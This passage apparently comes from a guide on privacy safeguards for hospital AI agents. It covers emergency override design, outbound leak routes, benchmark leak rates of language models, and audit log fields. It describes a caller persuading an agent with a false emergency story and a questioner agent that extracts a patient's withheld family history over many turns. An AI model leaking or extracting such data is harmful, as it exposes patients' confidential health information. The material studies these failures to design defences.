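The access periods are the trusts' stated rules, but the auditors found that some departments did not follow them. Under those rules, an Oslo doctor had to use the override for ordinary tasks such as preparing for the next day's clinic or reading a test result three weeks after the patient went home.

### Why a reason field does little

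All four trusts required a reason, but their systems accepted any word or character. Staff could also choose from prepared reasons, but they told the auditors that these fit their work poorly. A doctor whose reason is missing from the list will pick something close, so a reviewer learns little from it.

A better list would not stop snooping either, because Joan's neighbour, the clerk, could choose "emergency" as easily as a doctor could. To catch her, a reviewer needs evidence that she didn't supply, such as the time Joan arrived or the staff rota.

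The trusts had also given the override to too many people. In Tromsø, secretaries and nursing assistants could use the emergency version. In one Oslo department, neither a nurse nor two managers knew that the nurse could use the override. Staff in three of the four Oslo departments tested had borrowed one another's logins, and when that happens the log records the wrong person.

An override lasted an hour in Oslo and 24 hours in Tromsø, where it also opened the record to other staff. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered snooping. The health ministry promised to follow up, so the trusts may have fixed much of this since.

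Badly written restrictions can increase the use of break-the-glass access. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) tested rules that a person and three language models had written from the text of five public access policies. Between half and 70% of the rules that copied an explicit restriction refused something the full policy allowed, usually because another part of the policy granted it. If used unchecked, the four sets of rules would have withheld between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant. The researchers did not study overrides, but in a hospital each wrong refusal would give someone a good reason to use one.

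The more promising remedy is to make ordinary access follow the way staff actually work, as *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* recommends. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues report in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* that a hospital in Buenos Aires based its access rules on a qualitative study. Once routine work no longer requires the override, each remaining use is worth reviewing.

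### Opening only what the emergency needs

An override doesn't have to open everything. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose one that opens only the parts of a record relevant to the emergency. The doctor logs in, identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint, and sends readings from medical devices, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Software infers from the readings which emergencies the patient is having. Call this set S. A fixed list, E, pairs each kind of emergency with labels on past episodes of care. The labels that open are

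L = {l : (s, l) ∈ E for some s in S}

A label opens if the list pairs it with at least one current emergency, and an episode opens if it carries at least one open label. A separate authority then signs a digital token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted labels and an expiry time. The database returns only what the token allows. This process ignores the patient's consent settings, so an old restriction can't block emergency care.

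Muslim and Grégoire tested the selection step on synthetic records:

| Emergency | Opened, of 500 elements | Opened, of 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 110 (22.0%) | 145 (14.5%) |
| Hypoxia (low blood oxygen) | 100 (20.0%) | 146 (14.6%) |
| Stroke | 85 (17.0%) | 114 (11.4%) |
| Cardiac arrest | 84 (16.8%) | 116 (11.6%) |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 73 (14.6%) | 89 (8.9%) |
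| Hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) | 35 (7.0%) | 45 (4.5%) |

The researchers conclude that the method keeps the essential information, but they measured only how much it opened, and a method that opened nothing would score best. The smaller shares opened in the larger record are also not strong evidence, because nothing in the method limits the number of matching episodes. The drop presumably reflects how the researchers generated the data.

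If Joan arrived with low blood sugar, her doctors would learn about her drinking only if someone had thought to pair hypoglycaemia with a label for alcohol on the fixed list. Device readings are also a risky trigger, because a patient who has taken a paracetamol overdose can have normal readings for hours. An operator could sensibly adopt the list and the expiring token, but a clinician, not a device, should declare the emergency.

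### Keeping the override out of the agent's reach

If an agent could open its own restricted memory, anyone with a convincing story could try to make it do so. A caller might claim to be a paramedic with Joan in the ambulance. Instructing the model to be careful would still leave the decision with the model the caller is trying to persuade.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage cloud computing systems, which removes this decision from the agent. The agent holds no passwords or keys that would let it make changes. It proposes an action, and a separate service checks the proposal and issues a signed certificate. A broker, another piece of software, checks the certificate just before the action. It then creates a short-lived login that covers only that action, carries out the action and records the result.

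Emergency overrides take a separate route. An authorised person signs the request, and the broker checks the signature and applies a separate emergency policy. Each override raises an alert and leaves a permanent log entry. The agent has no access to the keys for this route, so nobody can obtain an override by persuading the agent.

The prototype that He and Yu tested blocked all nine kinds of forbidden or faulty request, in all 1,000 cases of each. The broker typically added 28 milliseconds to one kind of task and 137 to another, delays a doctor would not notice. But the tests involved changes to cloud systems, not reading health records, and they did not cover the emergency route.

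Within seconds of losing contact with the service it uses to check which certificates are still valid, the broker began refusing every request. Refusing is sensible when the request is to change a firewall, but in an emergency department it could lock out a doctor during a network fault. This is another reason to move important facts to the medical record, which hospitals already plan to keep available during failures.

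### A procedure for agent memory

The following procedure combines these designs with the lessons from Norway. It is a proposal that needs testing with clinicians before a hospital relies on it.

Only a clinician on shift in a department that treats emergencies can use the override. She logs in personally, gives a second proof of identity and presses a button in the hospital's software, outside any conversation with the agent. The button appears for every patient, so it doesn't reveal who has restricted items.

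The agent has no command that triggers the override. If a caller reports an emergency, the agent gives the emergency number and connects the caller to a nurse. It does the same if Joan's daughter finds her mother unconscious and phones the agent. The nurse can ask an authorised clinician to open the items, and the two of them can decide what the daughter needs to know.

The clinician chooses from a short list of situations, such as "unconscious, cause unknown". For that choice, the software might open items about allergies, medicines taken or stopped, alcohol and drugs, diabetes, seizures and recent falls. Clinicians write the list of items for each situation in advance, and the software applies it without using the agent's model. Transcripts and personal details, such as why Joan started drinking, stay closed. If the list omits something important, the clinician can click again to open the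 remaining clinical items, including any that the software failed to label. The log records this second click separately.

Emergency access lasts an hour, as it did in Oslo, and applies only to the clinician who used the override and the patient she is treating. She can renew it while treatment continues. A colleague who takes over has to use the override personally, so that the log records who saw what. The one-hour limit is a judgement, and a department might reasonably choose two hours.

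The software immediately alerts the privacy office and a senior clinician. Staff tell the patient once she is well enough, preferably in person. A detailed message in the portal could reveal the drinking to Joan's daughter, so any written notice should give the date and the department but not the contents. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (Parrish, 2026) goes further and proposes a card that patients carry, with a log where they can see each time it was read. The card is still only a concept.

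Ideally, no information from the override reaches the agent, so it can't repeat any on a later call. The software can show the items to the clinician as a plain list without sending them to the language model, which also avoids the errors a new summary could introduce. If she needs to ask questions about them, the software starts a separate session that has no web search or messaging and saves nothing to memory. When the override ends, the software closes the session and deletes its working context. If anything is worth keeping, the clinician enters it in the medical record under her own name.

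Some patients will want to refuse emergency access in advance. Helsenorge doesn't let Norwegians keep emergency staff out of their summary care record, but they can opt out of having one, and the service then deletes the record's contents. A similar rule would suit an agent, so that Joan could have it delete an item but couldn't keep the item and hide it from emergency doctors. The drawback is that a patient who distrusts the hospital may delete a fact that could help save her life.

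### Joan in the emergency department

Suppose the nurse corrected Joan's list of medicines but never dealt with the flag about her drinking, so the agent's item has not expired when an ambulance brings Joan in at 2:10 a.m. She is unconscious with low blood sugar, which staff treat at once, without waiting for a records search.

At 2:16 a doctor opens Joan's medical record. It shows that she stopped one of her medicines but contains nothing about alcohol. The doctor presses the emergency button, confirms Joan's identity and chooses "unconscious, cause unknown". One item appears, a note that Joan reported drinking again, with the date of the call.

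The item is months old, so the doctor can't treat it as a finding, but it is a reason to order an alcohol test, keep checking Joan's blood sugar after it recovers and watch for withdrawal. The doctor can ask the daughter the usual questions, including one about alcohol, without revealing what the screen showed. If the neighbour is working at the front desk that night, she sees the same button as everyone else, but her role doesn't let her use it.

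The override closes at 3:16. The next day a reviewer confirms that Joan was in the department and that the doctor was on shift and opened only the first set of items. The reviewer also notices that a flag about alcohol had been pending with a nurse for months, and reports this to the nurse's manager.

### How much reviewing this takes

The workload is simple to estimate:

reviewer hours per year = overrides per day × 365 × minutes per review ÷ 60

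The emergency department that Mullins, Morris and colleagues (2021) studied in *Use of My Health Record by Clinicians in the Emergency Department* has 23,000 visits a year, or 63 a day. Assume that each review takes 10 minutes and that a full-time reviewer has 1,600 hours a year for the work. The share of visits that lead to an override is also an assumption, so the table gives three possibilities:

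| Visits with an override | Overrides per day | Reviewer hours per year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 77 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 383 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 31.5 | 1,917 | 1.2 |

At 2%, the privacy office could read every case in about an hour and a half a week. At 50%, roughly the share of records in the Norwegian study, this department alone would need more than one full-time reviewer. If each review took 20 minutes, these hours would double.

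Reviewing every override in a whole record system would take too many people. Staff at the Oslo trust looked up records more than 100 million times a year. If only 1% of those lookups had been overrides, reviewing them all would have taken about 104 full-time people, and reviewing a 3% sample of them would have taken three. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* also concludes from a simulation that a large hospital could not review all its overrides and would struggle to check even a few percent.

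An operator should review every override of the agent's memory and treat a rising number as a fault in ordinary access. Statistical flagging can help sort a large log, but it would not remove the cause of the overrides. For example, if nurses keep using the override to find out which medicines patients have stopped, the agent is probably failing to get that information into the medical record.

A count of zero break-the-glass uses is also worth investigating. It may mean that there were no emergencies, or that the night staff don't know the button exists. A short drill every few months with an invented patient would show whether they do.

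## Controlling what the agent sends out

Checking the address can prevent a clerk from mailing test results to the wrong patient. A health agent can also leak information by telling the right recipient something they should not know, which an address check would miss.

Some sensitive facts have to enter the agent's working context, because it needs them to do its job. From there they can leave by several routes:

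| Route | Example of a leak | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The agent mentions Joan's drinking on a call | Whoever is listening |
| Drafted letter | A fitness-for-work letter names the medicine she stopped | Her employer |
| Message | A text reminder names an alcohol clinic | Anyone who sees her phone |
| Outside tool | A web search for a support group includes "alcohol" | The search company |
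| Tracker | Code on the chat page reports which topic she opened | An advertising company |
| Another agent | An insurer's agent asks about a claim and gets her family history | The insurer |

The audience rule checks who is present in the conversation, so it covers only replies. The other routes need their own checks because they can reach people who were never in the conversation, such as an employer who reads a letter a week later.

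### The employer's letter

Contextual integrity, the view behind the audience rule, helps show what such a check should examine. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it, describes each flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition attached to passing the information on, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty. Changing any of the five parameters can make a proper flow improper.

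| Parameter | Joan's call to the agent | A proper letter to her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Joan | Joan |
| Sender | Joan | The hospital, through its agent |
| Recipient | The people treating her | The manager named on her authorisation |
| Type of information | Her drinking and the medicine she stopped | What she can do at work, and until when |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | With her signed authorisation, to arrange her duties |

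If the agent adds the patient's drinking to the letter, only the type of information changes, but the letter becomes a serious breach. HIPAA generally requires a patient's authorisation before a hospital gives an employer information about them. If the agent sends the proper letter without that authorisation, only the transmission principle changes.

Joan's case is harder because she works at a bus depot. If she drives, her drinking may affect other people's safety, and a clinician should decide whether to restrict her duties. The letter to her employer can then include the driving restriction and its end date without the reason.

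### How much models include

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether language models can write messages like this. They generated 10 fictional people with an average of 147 attributes each, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a court case. They gave a model all of one person's attributes and asked it to write to a particular recipient for a particular purpose, such as to a landlord about a lease. Each person had about 46 such tasks.

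To determine what each message should contain, the researchers also had GPT-5 judge every attribute for every task from the viewpoints of someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept a label of "necessary" or "inappropriate" only when all the judgements agreed. The average task had about 7 necessary attributes and 84 inappropriate ones.

Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that a message included. The violation rate is the share of attributes that the model wrongly revealed at least once across five attempts at every task.

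| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The 69% therefore describes what a model revealed over more than 200 messages about one person. A single message reveals far less. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of attributes after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. If a model has a chance p of including a certain fact in one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages includes it is

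1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this probability is 23% for five letters and 64% for twenty. A hospital that tests an agent by reading one sample letter will usually miss the problem.

The models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. It is harder to explain why a model told a landlord in one message when the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, or told an emergency department in another about a withheld bonus.

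Telling GPT-5 to include only the strict minimum reduced violations, but its messages also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before writing worked better, with fewer violations and almost no loss of completeness. The true violation rates may be higher than the table shows, because the judging model counted an attribute only if the message stated it explicitly and in full. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it produced the labels.

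All of these models are now old. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, gave a similar test of 729 messages to a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, and varied the memory system that supplied its information:

| Memory available to the model | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful and free of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 34% | 33% |
| Complete history | 69% | 95% | 29% |
| HippoRAG, which searches a knowledge graph | 72% | 95% | 27% |
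| Mem0, which stores extracted facts | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| MilaMem, the researchers' prototype | 58% | 75% | 31% |

These rates count messages with at least one improper detail, so they can't be compared directly with those from CIMemories. They do show that a newer model still leaked in most of its messages. The model wrote messages that were both helpful and free of leaks slightly more often with no memory than with any of these systems. The researchers had switched off its reasoning, which probably made the results worse. *CI-Work* (2026) found the same problem in workplace agents, with violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%. The agents that did more of the task often committed more violations.

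### Recipients who keep asking

An insurer's representative can ask follow-up questions, unlike an employer who receives a single letter. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) built an agent that answers an insurer's questions on behalf of a hospital. The agent held a patient's record, with each item labeled to show whether the agent could disclose it. A second model played the insurer and tried to learn the patient's family medical history, which the agent was supposed to withhold. The second model had up to 100 turns and could adapt its questions to the agent's answers, while a third model checked for leaks.

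The more successful of two versions of this questioner obtained the history in 15 of 20 conversations (75%). An earlier method, which made repeated attempts but treated each as a new conversation, succeeded in 3 of 20 (15%). With only 20 patients, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance. Using a larger model as the questioner raised one version's success rate from 65% to 90%.

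The agent could also reveal a fact without stating it. In a test on mental health conditions, it mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. The questioner inferred the right condition in 70% of conversations, but it also guessed a condition for every patient who had none. An insurer might therefore also come away from a long conversation with a false diagnosis.

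With an honest questioner, the agent finished the claim in two to five turns and leaked nothing. Most successful attacks took between ten and twenty turns. A hospital could therefore pass claim conversations to a member of staff after about eight turns, with little effect on ordinary callers. This would not stop a questioner who succeeds earlier. The more basic fault was that the agent had access to the entire record. If the claim doesn't require the family history, the software should not load it.

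### When training makes an agent too helpful

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular job. Suppliers use it to make an agent warmer or quicker to act without asking. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that it can make a model worse at judging what information is appropriate to share in which setting, even when the examples contain nothing improper.

They generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses: one in which the assistant asked before looking through the user's emails or files, and one in which it looked without asking. They trained copies of the same models on one set of responses or the other, then tested the copies on CIMemories and on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model has to decide whether sharing something is appropriate.

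The models trained to go ahead without asking scored on average 70.2% lower than the originals on PrivacyLens and 15% lower on CIMemories. In the worst cases, accuracy on PrivacyLens fell from about 90% to between 6% and 12%. The models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%, so the drop came from the behaviour in the training examples, not from fine-tuning itself.

Existing datasets had a smaller effect. Two models scored 20% and 24% lower on PrivacyLens after training on empathetic conversations, and 17% and 19% lower after training on customer-support conversations. Training on school maths problems made almost no difference. The models trained on empathetic or customer-support conversations still did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and of handling harmful requests. A supplier that ran only those tests would miss the decline on PrivacyLens.

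The researchers used one small open model and OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, and the effect may be weaker in newer models. But a supplier that fine-tunes a phone agent for patients will probably want exactly these qualities, empathy and helpfulness. A hospital should ask its supplier to repeat the disclosure tests after each round of training, and to include examples in which the agent asks before it shares.

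### Checking the recipient and the purpose

Few kinds of recipient write to a hospital often, so staff can decide in advance what each may receive. For Joan's letter, the procedure could be:

1. The software takes the recipient's name and address from Joan's signed authorisation and never from the conversation. It also checks that the authorisation is still valid.
2. It looks up what an employer may receive for a fitness-for-work letter: tasks to avoid, adjustments needed and a review date.
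3. A clinician fills in those three fields. The model may tidy the wording, but it receives nothing else about Joan.
4. The software holds the letter if the final text contains anything outside the three fields.

The lists take staff time to write, and someone has to handle any request that fits none of them. The letter may also sound rather stiff, but an employer can accept that.

Other messages vary too much for a fixed list. A summary for a new physiotherapist may need to mention a fall, a medicine or a fear of stairs, so a model has to judge what is relevant. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues tested such a check with their prototype memory. A separate model examined each retrieved item and withheld sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them.

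The share of messages with a leak fell from 58% to 32%, and the share that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 31% to 46%. The share that were helpful, whether or not they leaked, fell from 75% to 70%. That is a good tradeoff, but nearly a third of messages still contained a leak, so this check isn't enough on its own.

The check passed or withheld each item as a whole. If one item records that Joan missed work because she was drinking and will be back on Monday, the check can't pass her return date without also passing the reason for her absence. Storing one fact per item would let the check pass the date and withhold the reason.

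The same researchers argue that such checks, like emergency overrides, belong outside the agent. The agent's job is to finish the task, so it will use whatever information helps.

### Asking a person first

A clinician should approve the letter to Joan's employer, and Joan should read it before it is sent. She knows what her employer has already heard and may notice a problem that nobody at the hospital would. The screen should show the recipient, the full text and every memory item used to write it.

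The agent should not decide when to ask for permission. In tests of Wang and colleagues' memory software, the agent never asked unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the tasks that required permission, depending on the model. A fixed rule, such as asking before anything leaves the care team, would avoid these failures.

If staff had to approve every message, 500 messages a day at 30 seconds each would take them more than four hours, and someone who approves hundreds of harmless reminders soon stops reading them. Reminders can use fixed wording that names no clinic or condition, so staff need to read only the messages that vary.

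### Limiting where tools can send information

Keeping each user's memory separate does not stop leakage through outside tools, because the agent can send out facts about the user it is helping. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction. The company that hosts the memory can see the assistant look something up, and the booking service sees the time it chose. A later session may recover the restriction from a summary. The survey also cites SPORE, a study in which stored secrets leaked into requests to outside tools in later sessions.

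An operator can list the destinations each tool may contact and block all others at the network, where the model cannot change the rules. The operator should also specify which fields each destination receives. A booking service might get a patient number, a clinic and a time. A free-text "notes" field would remove most of this protection, since the agent could write anything in it.

Web search is the hardest tool to restrict, because the query is free text. For common needs, the hospital can keep its own copy of a directory for the agent to search. Joan's agent could then find a support group without telling a search company that she wants one. But the copy goes out of date, and the agent can't answer questions that require the open web.

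A health agent should treat other companies' agents like any other outside service. It should send an insurer's agent only the fields that the claim requires, even if a request for more sounds reasonable.

Checking the agent's messages will not catch trackers, which run in the patient's browser and send data without going through the agent. The operator should keep advertising and third-party analytics code off every page where patients use the agent. It should also keep health topics out of page titles and web addresses, because trackers commonly collect both. The hospital will know less about how people use these pages, though it can still count visits on its own servers.

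### Placeholders for identifying details

An agent sometimes has to send information to an outside company for processing, such as the firm that hosts its language model. *Agent-Memory Protocol* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for medicine and finance that hides who the information is about. The software replaces names and other identifiers before it stores anything. It sends the model only what the current task needs, and puts the real details back when the answer returns. The host might see that "[PATIENT]" has an eye appointment on "[DATE]".

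Wang and colleagues tested a similar design of their own. On requests that needed no private details, a model with the user's full history included exact private details in 16% of its answers, compared with 0.33% with their software. When users had refused permission, just over 1% of answers still contained an exact detail. The software processed slightly more text than rival memory systems, but less than a third of what the full history required.

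Placeholders don't protect Joan from her employer, who knows the letter is about her. They also depend on software that recognises every identifying detail. It could miss "the only night-shift supervisor at the depot", which contains no name but could identify her to anyone who works there. Lin and colleagues point out that the table linking placeholders to real values must also be kept out of reach.

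### A limit on what repeated answers reveal

An outsider can learn a secret from many answers even if none of them states it. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meal-planning app that asks a user's agent for advice. The app cannot read the agent's memory, and no answer mentions diabetes. After enough suggestions suited to controlling blood sugar, the app's owner can infer that the user has diabetes.

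One design keeps the memory away from the model that writes the answers. Trusted software reads the memory and picks an instruction from a fixed public list, such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice" or a generic alternative. The model sees only the instruction. The software picks at random, with better odds for more useful instructions, so an observer can't be sure why it chose one. Each protected fact has its own budget, and each pick uses up part of the budget of every fact the software consulted. Once a fact's budget runs out, any request that would draw on that fact gets the generic instruction.

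This gives a guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much one fact can change what an observer sees. Let M be Joan's memory with the evidence of diabetes, and M′ the same memory with that evidence replaced by something else. Let O be any set of possible conversation records, and B the budget. Then

Pr[O | M] ≤ e^B × Pr[O | M′]

where e is about 2.718. No record can be more than e^B times as likely with the diabetes as without it, and the same holds with M and M′ exchanged. All the answers together can therefore multiply or divide an observer's odds by at most e^B. Suppose the app's owner begins with a 10% suspicion, which is odds of 1 to 9:

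| Budget B | Odds multiply by at most | Highest suspicion after all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

Kim and colleagues mostly used a budget of 2. They created 320 pairs of invented memories that differed only in the evidence for a protected fact, and asked the same questions of both memories in each pair. They then trained a classifier to tell the answers apart. This table gives the results for one of three small models over 16 questions. A score of 0.5 for telling the pairs apart is no better than guessing, and 1 means no mistakes. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

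| Defence | Telling the pairs apart | Needed personalisation | Unjustified personalisation | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, generic advice | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| None, full text of relevant memories | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Placeholders | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Only memories for that kind of task | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
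| DP-MemView, up to three picks per fact | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DP-MemView, budget spread over all planned picks | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

Filtering finished answers barely helped in this test, although it stopped nearly all disclosures of complete facts in the MemJoin tests. A filter can delete a sentence about diabetes, but the pattern of the remaining advice can still reveal the condition. Giving the agent only the memories relevant to the task did not help either, because the diabetes was relevant. Placeholders hid the diabetes perfectly, but only because the test replaced every item that differed, and the answers were less personalised than those written without any memory.

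DP-MemView did best in this comparison, but its drawbacks would grow with use. If each fact could be picked only three times, Joan's fourth question about food would get generic advice. An operator could renew the budget every month, but a monthly budget of 2 adds up to 24 over a year. The limit would then be e^24, or about 26 billion, which is too high to give any meaningful protection.

Random choice also gives some people advice meant for someone else, so unjustified personalisation is higher than with generic advice. The randomness can't simply be removed, because the classifier's score rose from 0.49 to 0.75 when the researchers made the software always pick the most useful instruction. An odd dinner suggestion does little harm, but no hospital should leave it to chance whether an agent takes a drug allergy into account.

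The guarantee also covers only the memories that the operator has marked as evidence for a protected fact. If nobody marks Joan's Thursday evening meetings as evidence about alcohol, the software can reveal them without using any of that budget. For now, this method suits apps that patients connect for convenience, where generic advice is a safe fallback. An app that needs to know about Joan's diabetes to keep her safe should ask her permission and receive the fact openly.

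## Designing the access log

A privacy officer can check what the agent told a clerk, or sent to an employer, only if software recorded it at the time. Hospital record systems have kept such logs for years. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, print this row from a system made by Epic, with the identities replaced:

| Staff member | Patient | Action | Time |
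|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | CHART REVIEW MEDICATIONS TAB SELECTED | 4/5/2020 2:22:23 |

The row records that A opened the patient's list of medicines, but not why. A curious neighbour who opened the same tab would have left an identical row. A was probably looking after the patient, though, because eight minutes earlier A had saved data to the patient's flowsheet, a chart for readings such as temperature.

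Logging more actions doesn't show why staff took them. Li and colleagues studied a neonatal intensive care unit whose log held 2.84 million actions on the records of 382 babies over four months, or about 7,400 per baby. The log distinguished 650 kinds of action, but each entry recorded only the staff member, patient, action and time.

Some logs have a reason column. *Facilitating Patient and Administrator Analyses of Electronic Health Record Accesses* (Duffy, 2013) shows a log from Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, where software filled in the reason automatically. The reason mostly repeated the user's job, such as "Anesthesiologist" or "Billing". One user appears as an operating-room nurse at 7:22 and as a nurse anaesthetist nine minutes later, so even the job is uncertain.

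The action codes can be obscure too. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) needed both a doctor and a data manager to read one log. The doctor opened parts of invented patients' records, and the data manager looked up which codes appeared. An agent's log should record actions in plain words from the start.

### What the law and the standards require

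HIPAA's one-sentence audit control standard requires organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*). Other parts of the Security Rule require them to review their logs regularly and give each user a unique identifier.

The rule doesn't list what a log entry must contain. It also defines a user as "a person or entity", so a hospital could give its phone agent one account and arguably comply, even though the log would never include the name of the clerk who asked the question.

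Federal certification for record software has more specific requirements. eCFR's *Standards for health information technology to protect electronic health information* requires a certified system's log to follow a content standard from the standards body ASTM and take its times from a synchronised clock. The system must also log changes to users' privileges and to the status of the log itself, such as someone switching it off. These requirements are also sensible for an agent's memory, even though it may be a separate, uncertified product.

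Two industry groups, HL7 and IHE, publish formats for log entries. HL7 maintains FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, and its AuditEvent format covers who did what, where, when and why. IHE publishes detailed instructions for using such standards. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* (Al-Issa, Ottom and Tamrawi, 2019) describes IHE's audit trail profile, which is meant to show which patients' records a user opened, which users opened a patient's record, and which logins failed. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* (2025) supplies ready-made AuditEvent entries. The current version of BALP, 1.1.4, is still for trial use and works with FHIR's fourth release, while HL7 is voting on the sixth.

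AuditEvent suits an agent fairly well. In the sixth-release ballot, HL7 counts access control decisions as events, so software can log a refusal as well as a disclosure. Several participants can appear in one entry, but only one as its initiator, according to documentation from the software company Medplum. The clerk can therefore be the initiator and the AI system a second participant. (Confusingly, FHIR calls every participant an "agent", including people.)

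The format also has a field for the purpose of each access. The guide for the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform uses one code for treatment and another for break-the-glass access. But a purpose that someone picks from a list is no more reliable than the reasons Norwegian staff gave for their overrides.

Standards for AI are at an early stage. In June, HL7 Austria (2026) published a first draft of an AuditEvent format for processing that involves AI. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes separate work on marking information that AI helped to produce. A simple label shows only that AI was involved, while a fuller record identifies the model and the prompt. In August, the contributors were still debating whether to make the label compulsory. This work will help a nurse trace where a note came from, but it doesn't record who was listening when an agent recalled something a patient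 had said in confidence.

### The fields an agent's log needs

In a record system, the person who wants the information usually opens it. With an agent, one person asks, software holds the login, and a third party may receive the result. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore want systems to establish "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain". A log for a health agent could do that with these fields:

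| Field | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Number and time | The entry's place in the sequence, and the time from a synchronised clock |
| Acting for | The person who asked, their role, and how they proved their identity |
| Software | The versions of the agent, model, instructions and memory software, and any other agent that passed on the request |
| Patient | The patient's number |
| Request | The type of request and the stated purpose, with a reference to the exact wording |
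| Present | Everyone in the conversation, and how the software knows |
| Items retrieved | The number and version of each memory item that entered the working context |
| Items refused | The number and version of each item that matched the request but that a rule blocked |
| Rule | The rule that allowed or blocked each item, and its version |
| Sent | Each destination, the fields sent, who approved them, and a reference to the final text |
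| Override | Who used break-the-glass, the situation chosen, and when access ended |

The model version matters because an update can change what an agent discloses, as the fine-tuning tests showed. If a patient complains in June about a call in March, the hospital needs to test the March version.

To log refused items, the software has to search all the patient's items outside the model and then apply the rule that determines which ones the caller may hear. If it searches only the permitted items, it can't record what it withheld. The extra search is worthwhile because a clerk's attempt to ask about a patient's drinking should be logged even if the clerk gets nothing.

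The software that applied the rule should record it in the rule field as a fixed code. A model asked why it mentioned something will give a plausible explanation, but that explanation may not be the actual cause. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for connecting agents to business software, requires fixed codes for every request that the software allows, refuses or fails to complete.

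Current memory products may record much less. Neo4j's *Privacy and audit* documents an agent-memory library that can log the type of read, the query, the user, the time and the number of results returned, but has no standard field for identifying those results. The library logs a read only where the developer has written an instruction to do so, because logging every read would double the database traffic. Logging every read is reasonable for a health agent despite the extra traffic.

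### The clerk's question

Suppose Joan's neighbour, the clerk, asks the agent why Joan missed her last appointment. The question could be proper, since a clerk who knows that a patient had no transport can arrange some. One of Joan's items, the note about her drinking, matches the question, but the audience rule blocks it. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 212 for this patient, Tuesday 10 November 2026, 16:10:07 |
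| Acting for | Staff member 3307, appointments clerk, personal login with second proof of identity |
| Software | Care-call agent 4.2, model version 9, instructions version 31, memory software 2.6; no other agent |
| Patient | 88214 |
| Request | Reason for missed appointment; stated purpose "scheduling"; wording at reference Q-5521 |
| Present | Staff member 3307, from login |
| Items retrieved | P-12, version 1 (public) |
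| Items refused | M-208, version 2 |
| Rule | P-12 allowed: public. M-208 blocked: viewer outside audience, rule version 3 |
| Sent | Reply to staff member 3307's screen; text at reference R-5521; no other destination |
| Override | None |

If the agent had used its own account and an ordinary log, the entry would have contained only the agent's name, Joan's number, "memory search" and the time. With the longer entry, a reviewer can see that the clerk asked for more than a date and that the agent withheld the item. The entry can't show that the two women are neighbours, and the clerk's stated purpose proves little.

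The clerk must never see the entry, because even a count of refused items would tell her that the agent was withholding something.

### Keeping the agent out of its own log

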